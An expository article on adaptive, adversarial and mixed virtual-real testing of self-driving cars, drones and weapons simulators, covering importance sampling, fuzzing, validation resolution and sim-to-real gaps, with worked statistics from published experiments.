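Adaptive testing uses earlier results to choose each new scenario, and is meant to expose such errors before a system enters service. Nearly all the detailed experiments concern self-driving cars. In some, researchers estimated a crash rate with hundreds or thousands of times fewer tests than they would have needed with ordinary simulated traffic.

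### From a biased sample to a failure rate

An adaptive program needs a score and a way to improve it. For the patrol drone, the score could be how close the classifier comes to labelling a civilian truck as military. If thick haze raises the score, the program tries more haze, then haze with a low sun. Many programs use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In a driving test, the software controlling the simulated traffic earns a reward whenever the tested car crashes.

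The resulting collection of failures is far worse than what occurs in ordinary use, and importance sampling can correct for this. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure for cars in four steps: start from the natural frequencies, calculate a harder set of frequencies, test the system on cases drawn from the harder set, and convert the results back to the natural frequencies.

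The conversion gives each failure a weight. As before, q(s) is the share of real sightings of kind *s*. Let t(s) be the share that the program gives it in the test, and let e be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ eᵢ · q(sᵢ)/t(sᵢ)

Suppose haze with a low sun occurs in one sighting in 1,000, the classifier errs on a fifth of those sightings, and it never errs otherwise. The true rate is two errors in 10,000 sightings. If testers simulate 1,000 sightings at natural frequencies, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors. If the program instead makes half the sightings hazy with a low sun, they see about 100 errors. They count each one as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of an error, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 9.5 percent of that rate. Sampling at natural frequencies would need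 about 555,000 sightings to be as precise.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole campaign, because t(s) cancels out:

Σ t(s) · f(s) · q(s)/t(s) = Σ q(s) · f(s)

The cancellation works only where t(s) is above zero, so any kind of sighting that can occur and cause an error must have some chance of appearing in the test. If the farm trailer makes up one sighting in 2,000 and the classifier always gets it wrong, the true error rate rises to seven in 10,000. A program that never generates trailers still produces an estimate of two in 10,000, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 in 10,000.

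Giving trailers a small chance of appearing may not help much. If the program generates a trailer once in 100,000 tests, the condition is met, but 99 out of 100 campaigns of 1,000 tests will contain no trailer and will still give an estimate of about two in 10,000. In the remaining campaign, one trailer with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 5 percent. The estimates are correct on average, but an authority sees only one campaign.

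### A simulated highway

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied importance sampling to continuous highway traffic. They took their natural frequencies from two University of Michigan recording projects, one of which covers 34.9 million miles, and kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second in daylight on dry roads. They then calculated how often drivers in a given position choose each of 33 manoeuvres (a left lane change, a right lane change and 31 accelerations).

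The researchers could not make every simulated driver aggressive, because each test's weight is the product of the weights of its altered choices. If each altered choice has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average squared weight of a test is 1.25 with one altered choice, about 3 with five and about five billion with 100. With that many altered choices, the estimate would depend on a few tests with enormous weights.

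Feng and colleagues therefore alter the behaviour of one car at a time, and only at dangerous moments. At each one-second step, the program scores every manoeuvre open to the nearby cars:

criticality = natural frequency × chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash

The second factor depends on how the tested car will react, which is unknown, so the program uses a surrogate model built from standard formulas for following and changing lanes. When a nearby car's total criticality is high enough, the program draws that car's next manoeuvre partly from the natural frequencies and partly from the criticality scores. All other cars behave naturally. In the experiments, the program altered only about 1.6 percent of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

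The researchers tested two simulated cars, one that followed the standard formulas and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each test was a 400-metre drive. For the first car, reaching a set precision took 87,400 tests in adaptive traffic and 43.9 million in natural traffic, about 500 times as many. For the learned car, it took 23,200 tests in adaptive traffic and 141 million in natural traffic, about 6,000 times as many. The exact gain is unstable, since the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400 when the researchers repeated the learned car's evaluation ten times at each of three settings.

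The speed of testing depends on how well the surrogate predicts the tested car. Feng and colleagues recommend drawing half of the altered manoeuvres from the natural frequencies, so a manoeuvre that the surrogate wrongly rates as harmless still occurs at least half as often as in natural traffic. This protects the estimate from bias, but testers find that kind of crash no faster than they would in ordinary simulated driving. With 23,200 tests instead of 141 million, they would probably miss it. The results for the learned car are somewhat reassuring. Although the surrogate used different rules from the car, the researchers found the same rates for all five types of crash in adaptive and natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment.

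All these crashes came from the 33 permitted manoeuvres. The strongest braking among them is 4 metres per second squared, and a car on a dry road can brake about twice as hard. The tests therefore exclude a driver ahead who brakes at full force. They also exclude rain, darkness and pedestrians, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test perception. They wrote that the learned car, at 1.54 million miles per accident, was safer than human drivers on highways, who average 479,000, but this compares a simulated car in restricted traffic with people on real roads.

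### A real car in simulated traffic

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced part of this procedure with a neural network that learns how often the most dangerous nearby car should make its adversarial manoeuvre (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Crashes are so rare that most training data are useless to such a network, so they discarded every moment when the other cars' choices could hardly affect the risk of a crash. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with the full data.

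Some of those crashes involved sequences of manoeuvres that nobody had written down. In one, a car cut in ahead, a second changed lanes from behind and a third accelerated, until the three had boxed in the tested car. In another, a car cut in to force the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a different car used the gap to change lanes into its path. Both sequences were unlisted but inside the test space, since every step was one of the same 33 manoeuvres.

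For the crash-rate estimates, Feng and colleagues required a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent. Ordinary sampling reaches this after about 30 crashes, or 30/p tests, where p is the probability of a crash per test. That is ten times the 3/p needed for a failure-free demonstration. On a simulated two-lane highway, reaching this precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in adaptive traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, the numbers were 1.7 million and 1,800. They also reused the adaptive environment for a second car, without retraining the environment, and obtained an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic.

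The 234 million natural tests used to check the results contained only about 37 crashes, at the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests. That is enough to confirm the total rate to within about 27 percent, but it leaves few crashes for checking each type separately.

The experiments also showed that the network underestimated the crash rate if it trained only on tests it had selected itself. Once it stopped trying a dangerous manoeuvre, it received no more evidence that the manoeuvre mattered. Feng and colleagues write that such training can favour policies that avoid crashes that are hard to evaluate, which makes the tested car appear safer. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that tried an adversarial manoeuvre 1 percent of the time. A parallel testing loop that concentrates on past failures could have the same defect, so it should keep some tests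 that don't depend on earlier results.

The researchers then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. It drove on a four-kilometre highway loop and an urban track, both in Michigan, while a computer simulated the other vehicles. The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after about 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban track. Feng and colleagues estimated that reaching the same precision in natural traffic would take 25 million and 21 million tests, about 100,000 times as many.

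Nobody drove those millions of loops, so the track estimates cannot be checked against an independent measurement. The track tests also used simpler traffic than the simulations, because the researchers calculated that their full traffic model would still require around 10,000 loops, too many for a university group. The reduction to 156 tests came partly from better sampling and partly from an easier estimation problem. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* leaves out this qualification. It gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline and a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, in its first paragraph.

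The Lincoln received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, directly from the simulation, and didn't have to detect them with its cameras. The tests therefore exercised its planning, steering and brakes, with a real communication delay averaging 33 milliseconds. This detail matters more for a system like the patrol drone, because an equivalent test would send the drone the exact position and type of each truck, and its classifier would not be tested. Feng and colleagues say their work mainly covers moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in a common description of driving scenarios. They expect testers could add other layers, such as weather, by collecting enough natural data.

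### Later work on crash rates

Later researchers have worked on the mismatch between the tested car and the car assumed in the program. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) kept the rule of altering only critical choices and added control variates, a kind of correction that testers could also use for the drone's recognition distance. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) again used dense reinforcement learning, this time to generate an adaptive test environment, and compared crash-rate estimates from the new and earlier kinds of environment for three car models. The 2025 assessment of Autoware.Universe by Liu, Yan and colleagues extended accelerated testing to a complete driving system.

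Adapting tests to one particular system should reduce the number needed, but it also ties them more closely to the version under test. When developers retrain the drone's classifier, a search adapted to the old version may concentrate on weaknesses that no longer exist. The estimate stays unbiased if the program still gives every dangerous sighting some chance of appearing, but the search may lose most of its speed until the program has learned about the new version.

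In a research feature from Tsinghua University, where he now works, Feng describes the method as AI against AI. He expects such research to be critical for the manufacturers, governments and insurers who decide whether self-driving cars are ready. For certification, the method's main achievement is a crash rate with a stated error. That error covers chance variation in the sample, but somebody still has to justify the natural frequencies from other evidence.

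### Searches that only look for failures

Engineers who want to find bugs rather than estimate a crash rate don't need the weights. A fuzzer for driving software starts from a few seed scenarios and changes them, for example by turning sunshine into rain or moving a pedestrian, to search for conditions that cause a crash. In 2023, Jiarun Dai, Min Yang and colleagues at Fudan University used this approach on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They built their seeds from recorded movements of real vehicles and pedestrians instead of the handwritten scenarios earlier researchers had used. In a commentary on the work, *优化无人驾驶系统仿真模糊测试*, Shen Xuemin (2023) of the University of Waterloo reports that this improved accident finding by at least 203 percent.

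A fuzzer can find the same fault hundreds of times, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of what engineers have learned. The Fudan team also sorted 500 accidents of 50 types more accurately than an earlier tool had. For 50 accidents, they then compared the state of the simulation with the activity inside Apollo to find the module at fault. According to Shen, they identified the correct module in 44 cases, taking three minutes on average, while a human analyst needed 4.4 hours. Developers may find this more useful than additional crashes, because they then know which module to repair.

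*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tests Apollo's perception, which is closer to the drone's problem. Its tool, SimsV, repeatedly applies a predefined set of changes in a detailed simulator, looks for errors in what the software perceives, and then checks whether they affect the whole system. This check is useful because many perception errors are harmless. For example, the drone might misclassify a tractor as a lorry without sending anyone after it. SimsV found weaknesses in Apollo, but only ones that its predefined changes and the simulator's images could reveal.

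Fudan researchers later had to build a separate fuzzer for automated parking. Bu, Dai and colleagues explain in *APSFUZZ* that tests designed for public roads don't suit parking, where vehicles behave differently and testers need different criteria for failure. Parking systems on sale were still having collisions that even a very thorough search of road scenarios would not have found.

Other groups give the simulated traffic an adjustable level of aggression. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* describes opponents with a difficulty factor, set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in simulated tests against a learned driving policy. At the lowest setting, the other car changed speed smoothly and hardly affected the tested one. Such a scale lets testers raise the difficulty gradually and see where a system begins to fail. It does not measure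 how often a car will meet a driver of difficulty 0.8, so a pass at that level cannot be converted directly into a crash rate.

*Real-world Troublemaker* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a real automated car against a physical target, a remotely controlled motorised base with a car-like shell, on a track at Tongji University in Shanghai. The car turned left across the target's path. Cloud software predicted the car's best response to each possible move by the target and chose the target's speed to create a conflict, while penalising jerky or illegal driving. In the standard method used as the baseline, the target starts at a set moment and drives straight at a constant three metres per second.

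Severe conflicts were 3.5 times as frequent with the reactive target as with a target that ignored the car, based on at least 30 valid runs of each method. Zhang and colleagues define a severe conflict as one in which the two vehicles reach the crossing point less than 2.3 seconds apart. The frequency of these conflicts measures how demanding the test was, since a car can handle a severe conflict well. A target that ignores the car is an easy baseline to beat. Still, both vehicles were real, so a failure in this test would need no further confirmation on hardware. The experiment covered one manoeuvre at one junction, and the researchers did not consider weather or road conditions.

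*VP-AutoTest*, a platform another Tongji group presented in December 2025, can use either real or simulated opponents. Its software makes them more aggressive when the tested car copes well. In one example, an oncoming vehicle accelerated from 9 to 12 kilometres an hour as the tested car turned left, and the tested car failed to give way. In another, the tested car merged too close to an accelerating vehicle and the two scraped sides. In both cases the driving software followed fixed rules and had no learned component. Under adversarial testing, the share of hazardous moments, defined as those with less than 2.5 seconds to a collision, rose from 2.64 to 5.80 percent. The researchers did not convert this into a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

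The platform in *VP-AutoTest* uses "parallel deduction" to remove apparent failures from the record. Safety drivers often take control when they don't need to, and *VP-AutoTest* cites research in which 77 percent of takeovers were the driver's choice. After a takeover, the platform therefore lets the driving software continue in simulation to see whether it would have handled the situation. In the published example, a safety driver slowed down during a left turn and let an oncoming car pass at 19 kilometres an hour. In the simulation, the software turned first and the oncoming car slowed down to let it through.

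That result depends on the simulated driver slowing down. The real driver might not have, in which case the takeover prevented a crash. Developers can use parallel deduction to decide which takeovers to investigate first. If an authority let them delete takeovers from the safety record on this basis, errors in the simulated drivers would make the car look safer than it is.

### People in the loop

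In *From Optimizable to Interactable*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University argue that AI-generated scenarios cannot accurately reproduce people's unpredictable behaviour. In March 2026 they presented IMPACT, a framework that puts people into a combined virtual and real test. An operator wearing a mixed-reality headset can place an obstacle on the road by looking at a spot, make a car break down or disable a roadside sensor. Other participants use driving simulators to control real or simulated vehicles.

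The testbed is a model road network measuring nine metres by five, at a scale of 1:14. The main experiment used a line of eight vehicles, alternating between real models and simulated ones. Four people drove vehicles in the line, and a standard controller with no learned component steered and spaced the rest. Another operator decided when the leading vehicle should brake. The effect of the braking travelled back along the line, the gaps shrank to the equivalent of less than five metres at full scale, and vehicles collided. No two models touched, because simulated vehicles separated them.

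The human drivers behaved differently from the controller, reacting late and then overcorrecting. But the "sudden" braking was preset, and the operator chose only its timing. The leading vehicle slowed from 10 to 1 kilometre an hour at 0.28 metres per second squared, less than a twentieth of the deceleration in emergency braking. IMPACT also checks each command and can reject those that would produce a negative speed or an abrupt jump in steering. People bring ideas that no generator would produce, but they can carry out only those the interface allows. A soldier playing the enemy in such a test could drive a truck behind a barn, but could cover it with a patterned tarpaulin only if the engineers had provided one.

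Human opponents also make a failure rate harder to estimate. Importance sampling requires the probability of each action the test chose, and nobody knows how likely a particular operator was to brake at a particular moment. The collisions in the experiment show that such a line of vehicles can fail under a modest disturbance, but they can't be used to calculate how often it would.

All the failures in these experiments came from settings or actions that the designers had made available, even when the combination surprised them. The experiments differ in which parts of the test were real and in whether the researchers estimated a failure rate.

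| Experiment | System tested | Real hardware | Main result | Failure rate estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Two simulated cars, one of them learned | None | About 500 and 6,000 times fewer tests | Yes, for simulated highway traffic |
| Feng and colleagues (2023), track tests | Autoware | The car and the tracks | Estimates after about 156 and 117 tests | Yes, for simplified traffic |
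| Fudan fuzzing, in Shen | Apollo | None | Accident finding improved about threefold | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | An automated electric car | Both vehicles | Severe conflicts 3.5 times as frequent | No |
| *VP-AutoTest*, adversarial test | Rule-based driving software | Mixed platform | Hazardous moments up from 2.64 to 5.80 percent | No |
| Dong and colleagues | A line of vehicles, some driven by people | Some of the scale models | Collisions between real and simulated vehicles | No |

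### Failures that belong to a group

The collisions in IMPACT are a simple form of emergent behaviour, because the first vehicle slowed down gently and the danger developed from the reactions of those behind it. Traffic engineers already know that braking can grow into a wave along a line of vehicles, so the experiment reproduced a familiar group effect. The automated vehicles damped the wave while the human drivers amplified it, so testing either kind of vehicle alone would have given misleading results about the mixed line.

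*VP-AutoTest* describes a test in which three real and three simulated vehicles approached a junction and agreed among themselves who should go first, using software that had performed well in simulation. About four seconds into the mixed run, one car stopped in the middle of the junction. The researchers traced this to another car, which had braked more gently than its simulated version. This was meant to keep passengers comfortable, but it brought the two cars close enough to trigger the first one's emergency response. All six vehicles got through safely, but the researchers concluded that the method needed more work before use on real vehicles.

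The combined test revealed the stop, which simulation alone had missed and a wholly real test would have needed six cars to show. The cause was a small difference in how one vehicle braked, which would probably have seemed unimportant in a test of that vehicle alone. The patrol drones could fail in a similar way if the first drone's reports arrived a second later in flight than in simulation and the second drone had already turned towards the wrong truck.

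Before trusting an adaptive search for swarm failures, an authority would want live trials to reproduce a group failure that the search had found in simulation. *VP-AutoTest* instead reports a failure that appeared only after real vehicles joined the simulated ones. In IMPACT, the collisions occurred in the mixed environment from the start, and the researchers did not repeat them with eight real vehicles. Neither experiment therefore shows how many group failures found in simulation would also occur in the field, or how many real ones the simulation would miss.

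## Experiments comparing simulated, mixed and live results

A drone may pass a test in simulation and fail it in the air, or fail in simulation and pass in the air. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can put a dangerous drone into service. To learn how often each occurs, researchers have to run the same tests in more than one setting.

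### Where the gap comes from and how researchers measure it

Sensors are one source of the gap, since a rendered picture of a truck may lack the noise and glare of a real photograph. Physics is another, because real motors wear and real tyres slip. A simulator may also leave out small delays. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay can affect whether the car stops in time. Real drivers and soldiers may also react to a machine differently from the software agents that stand in for them.

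A test may have only some of these problems, so the survey divides each test into six parts, any of which can be real or simulated: the surroundings, the other road users, sensing, localization (how the vehicle works out where it is), the vehicle's motion, and its computer and control software. None of the 235 studies focused mainly on the gap in localization. This omission is notable for military drones because an enemy may jam their satellite signals.

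Researchers can compare simulated and real sensor data, the resulting movements, or the final verdicts, and a small difference in one can become a large difference in the next. For example, the patrol drone might follow any vehicle to which its classifier gives a military score above 0.60. If the simulated haze is slightly too thin, a civilian truck may score 0.58 in simulation and 0.62 in flight. The drone would then follow the truck only in flight, even though the simulated and real images look almost identical. For a truck that scores 0.20, a much larger error in the haze would not change whether the drone follows it.

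The survey found 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception and 96 that compared driving behaviour, but only 34 that compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of the survey's four families of measures, and three used all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell how many studies had traced a difference in the images to a changed verdict. They recommend publishing the full count of paired results, including how often a system passed in simulation but failed in reality, because an authority would need that number to judge a pass in simulation.

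### Emergency braking at Chang'an University

The most direct Chinese comparison of combined and real testing concerns automatic emergency braking. Zhang and colleagues at Chang'an University tested four scenarios from the 2024 edition of C-NCAP, China's programme for rating new-car safety, at 30, 40 and 50 kilometres an hour. They ran both fully real tests and combined tests, which put a real car into virtual scenarios, and repeated each experiment 15 times. If they ran every scenario at every speed, each method had 12 conditions and 180 runs.

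They compared the recorded speeds and accelerations using the Fréchet distance. A common way to picture it is a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Both may vary their pace but neither may turn back, and the distance is the shortest leash that lets them finish:

d(P, Q) = min over a, b of max over t of |P(a(t)) − Q(b(t))|

Here P and Q are the two curves, and a and b set the pace of the walk along each. Because the pace may vary, two runs can be close by this measure even if one car braked later. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the time to collision at which braking began.

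The average ratio of Fréchet distances between combined and real tests was close to 1.0, which presumably means that a combined run differed from a real one about as much as two real runs differ from each other. The trigger times showed no statistically significant difference. Discrepancies in pure simulation were larger than those in the combined test by 0.528 metres per second in speed and 1.150 metres per second squared in acceleration. The communication delay between the platform and the car stayed well below the tolerable limit.

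These are good results for combined testing, and they fit its design, since a real car supplies the braking that pure simulation reproduced poorly. But a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. With 15 runs per method in one condition, a difference must be about one standard deviation between runs for an ordinary test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If trigger times varied by 0.1 seconds from run to run, the experiment could easily miss an average shift of 0.05 seconds, or 0.7 metres of travel at 50 kilometres an hour. To show that two methods agree, testers can use an equivalence test, in which they state the largest acceptable difference in advance and try to rule out anything larger.

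The combined method used roughly 40 to 70 percent fewer resources than real testing, so testers could run between 1.7 and 3.3 times as many tests with the same resources. That gain is useful for a test track but small compared with what estimating rare failures requires. Even at the upper figure, the bound that failure-free trials place on the failure rate falls only from 3/n to about 0.9/n.

The agreement also covers only the parts of the car that the combined test exercises. If the platform sends the car a virtual pedestrian's position, much as the Lincoln in Michigan received the positions of other vehicles, the test does not exercise the camera.

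### The smallest error that a validation method can detect

The chance of missing a real difference depends on the comparison method as well as the number of runs. *Study on Validation Resolution of Digitized Test Simulation Model Validation Method* (Ning Xiaolei, 2025) examines this for weapons testing at the Huayin Ordnance Test Center. It defines a method's validation resolution as the smallest difference between live and simulated data at which the result changes from "consistent" to "inconsistent". The method does not detect smaller differences, which fall in its "blind zone".

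An engineer can find the method's resolution by experiment. The engineer generates artificial "live" data, copies them with a small known error to make "simulated" data, and uses the method to test whether the two sets agree. If they pass, the engineer increases the error and repeats the test. The resolution is the first error at which the test fails.

Ning ran this procedure on random series, raising the errors in the mean and the variance together. Comparisons based on distance or mean squared error detected nothing until both errors reached about 1.2. Correlation coefficients and grey relational analysis, which compares the shapes of curves, detected nothing even at 1.5. The best method, probability correlation analysis, detected errors of 0.2. It calculates where each live value falls within the distribution of simulated values, so it responds to changes in spread as well as in the average.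 Ning had helped develop that method earlier, and the ranking applies to the kinds of error Ning chose to add.

Simulated results can correlate perfectly with live results and still be inaccurate, for example if the simulator places every missile exactly half a metre too far to the left. Control variates can still use such a simulator because they correct the constant error with live trials. But an engineer who takes the correlation as proof of accuracy will accept a bad model.

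The resolution needed depends on the decision. Ning calculates the chance that a missile hits a target 2.3 metres square when its errors are normally distributed in both directions. With no average offset, a standard deviation of 0.70 metres gives an 81 percent chance of a hit, while 0.75 metres gives 77 percent. To know the hit rate to within five percentage points, testers therefore need a model accurate to about five centimetres and a validation method that can detect errors that small. For a margin of ten points, ten centimetres is enough.

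The practical case is an anti-tank missile that follows a laser beam to its target. The traditional simulator left out a misalignment between two axes, and its simulated guidance was more accurate than the guidance recorded by telemetry in live firings. Such an omission can greatly change the estimated hit rate. In Ning's table, a missile with a scatter of 0.5 metres hits 96 percent of the time if it has no average offset, but 81 percent if its average offset is half a metre in each direction.

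Ning then fed measured misalignments into the simulator, which made it a combined virtual-real system, and required it to match live flights to within 0.3 metres in position, 10 metres per second in speed and half a degree in attitude. Three common methods, including correlation, passed both the traditional simulator and the combined one, so an authority that received only those checks would have accepted the traditional simulator, which was known to be wrong. Probability correlation analysis rejected the traditional simulator and passed the combined one.

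A report that a simulator "passed validation" should state the smallest error the check could have detected. Even a check that can detect small errors covers only the flights compared. Ning could add the misalignment because engineers had already identified and measured it.

### One small car in four settings

Verdicts can change between settings even when the course and the software stay the same. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a small model car around indoor tracks in four ways:

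- in pure simulation;
- with the real car moving in the room but receiving simulated sensor data;
- in mixed reality, with virtual obstacles inserted into the real car's live sensor data;
- with real obstacles and nothing simulated.

Motion-capture cameras tracked the car 100 times a second to keep the virtual scene aligned with the room. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on about 180,000 real images from the first room, that turned camera images directly into steering and speed. The other used a depth sensor, conventional software to detect obstacles, and a separate planner. The researchers counted a failure when the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

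| System and course | Fully real | Mixed reality | Real car, simulated sensors | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
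| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the bend, simulation wrongly predicted that the camera network would fail and that the depth-sensor system would succeed. The camera network had been trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked too different. On a structural similarity scale where identical images score 1, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the unfamiliar room, simulation wrongly predicted that the camera network would succeed, because the simulated background was too plain to cause the errors that the real one did.

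The simulated physics was also inaccurate. The simulated car travelled 30 percent too far at a given throttle, and its left turns were 45 percent too tight, although its right turns were much closer to the real car's. Using the real car removed nearly all of this error, because the same car then supplied the motion in both tests. It did not correct the verdicts, because the car was still receiving simulated images.

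To separate the causes of failure, Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated the bend with the depth-sensor system but gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception had therefore caused the failures in the real runs, which the earlier simulation had not reproduced.

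The samples are so small that two settings with different true failure rates could both produce four failures in eight runs. The 95 percent interval for either rate runs from 16 to 84 percent. The researchers also kept running the real car until they had at least four successes, so the 50 percent figure is rough. The car hit the obstacle in the same place in mixed reality as in the real runs, which is better evidence for mixed reality. The experiment used one model car, two rooms and a simple simulator, and a better simulator might have a smaller gap.

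For the patrol drone, the equivalent test would insert virtual trucks into the live camera feed. This is more promising than sending the drone a truck's position, because the classifier has to work on largely real images. But the truck is inserted after the light has passed through the lens, so real snow on the glass would blur the road and leave the truck sharp, and real haze would not dim the truck unless engineers dimmed it themselves. Alignment was also worse away from the centre of the image. With two virtual obstacles placed side by side, the overlap between their real and inserted outlines fell from 75 percent at 40 centimetres to 29 percent at 160 centimetres.

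### Cheap and detailed simulators

Two simulators can produce results that differ from each other as well as from reality. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 traffic scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The simple ones gave the driving software exact information about its surroundings and used basic equations of motion. The detailed ones modelled the physics more fully, and one also simulated laser scans.

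The paired simulators gave the same result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. In nearly all of these scenarios, neither simulator showed a failure. Both showed a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, and a failure in one simulator also occurred in the other at most about a quarter of the time.

Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a simulator used for safety testing. If the patrol drone mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000, a simulator in which it never makes a mistake agrees with reality 99.9 percent of the time and reveals none of the errors. An authority should ask what share of known real failures also occur in the simulator.

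SimFusion trains a classifier on paired runs to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the two simulators will produce the same verdict. A search program then generates new scenarios. Those with a predicted chance of agreement above 0.8 run in the simpler simulator, and the rest run in the detailed one. In equal time, this method found an average of 156 failures per campaign that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 74 when every scenario ran in the detailed simulator. It also used 31 percent fewer detailed runs.

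Sorokin and colleagues' own comparison suggests that most of the gain came from mixing the simulators, rather than from the learned predictions they credit. SimFusion found only 17 to 22 percent more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random.

The method also missed failures. When samples of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator were rerun in the detailed one, 20 percent failed in the emergency-braking study and 16 percent in the FrenetiX study. That is tolerable for engineers who want to find many bugs quickly, but it would be a serious error to count the scenarios that were not rerun as passes in a safety case. Neither study used a real vehicle, so a "confirmed" failure is one that the detailed simulator reproduced, and the model-car experiment shows that such failures can be false alarms.

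### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

AI air combat is the best-known military case of learned software moving from simulation to a full-sized aircraft. In August 2020, Heron Systems' program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program received its opponent's exact position, which in a real fighter has to be estimated from sensor data.

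In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The first tests combined real and virtual elements, with the agents flying the real aircraft against simulated opponents. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said afterwards that the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they had not needed to during the dogfights.

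The flights show that agents trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter in close combat. They are much weaker evidence of how well simulation predicts the outcome of a fight. DARPA didn't disclose who won, so outsiders can't compare the live engagements with the simulated 5–0 result.

DARPA also reported that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. If one fixed version had flown all 21 without a fault, testers could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 13 percent per flight. Because the software changed so much, the last version has a much shorter record. The changes helped development, since engineers used each flight to correct the software for the next. Chinese researchers want the same kind of repeated correction from parallel testing, and the DARPA teams did it with a real aircraft and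 a pilot ready to take over.

### A bound on the gap with stated confidence

None of these comparisons sets a limit on how much simulated and real results could differ under conditions between those tested. Researchers can calculate such a limit if they know how fast the difference can change. Suppose testers vary haze from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and find that the drone's simulated and real recognition distances differ by at most 30 metres at the tested levels. Suppose they also know that this difference cannot change by more than 200 metres per unit of haze. No haze level is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the difference is at most 30 + 0.05 × 200 = 40 metres everywhere on the scale.

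In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) generalise this idea to simulators with random effects. They compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. They look for a function γ(x, u), where x is the robot's state, such as position and heading, and u is the command it receives. For every state in a bounded region and every command on a finite list, γ(x, u) must be at least as large as the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state.

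Their method has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so close together that every state in the region lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. For each sample state and each command, run the simulator many times and average the results.
3. Fit a function g(x, u) that is at least as large as the measured difference at every sample, plus a margin for random error.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples and another for random error there.

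The result, for each component of the state, is

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + Lε + δ

The Lipschitz constant L is the sum of three limits on how fast the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function can each change from one state to the next. The margin δ covers the error from averaging a finite number of runs. If the simulator's variance is at most M and each average uses n runs, the chance that an average is off by more than δ is at most M/(δ²n), by Chebyshev's inequality.

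The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. The bound covers a four-by-four-metre square, all headings, and speed and turning commands from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers then designed a controller that allows for the gap. It hit no obstacles in 1,000 runs from one starting position, whereas an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's randomness had hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same position. The researchers state 95.95 percent confidence that the new controller's average path meets the requirement.

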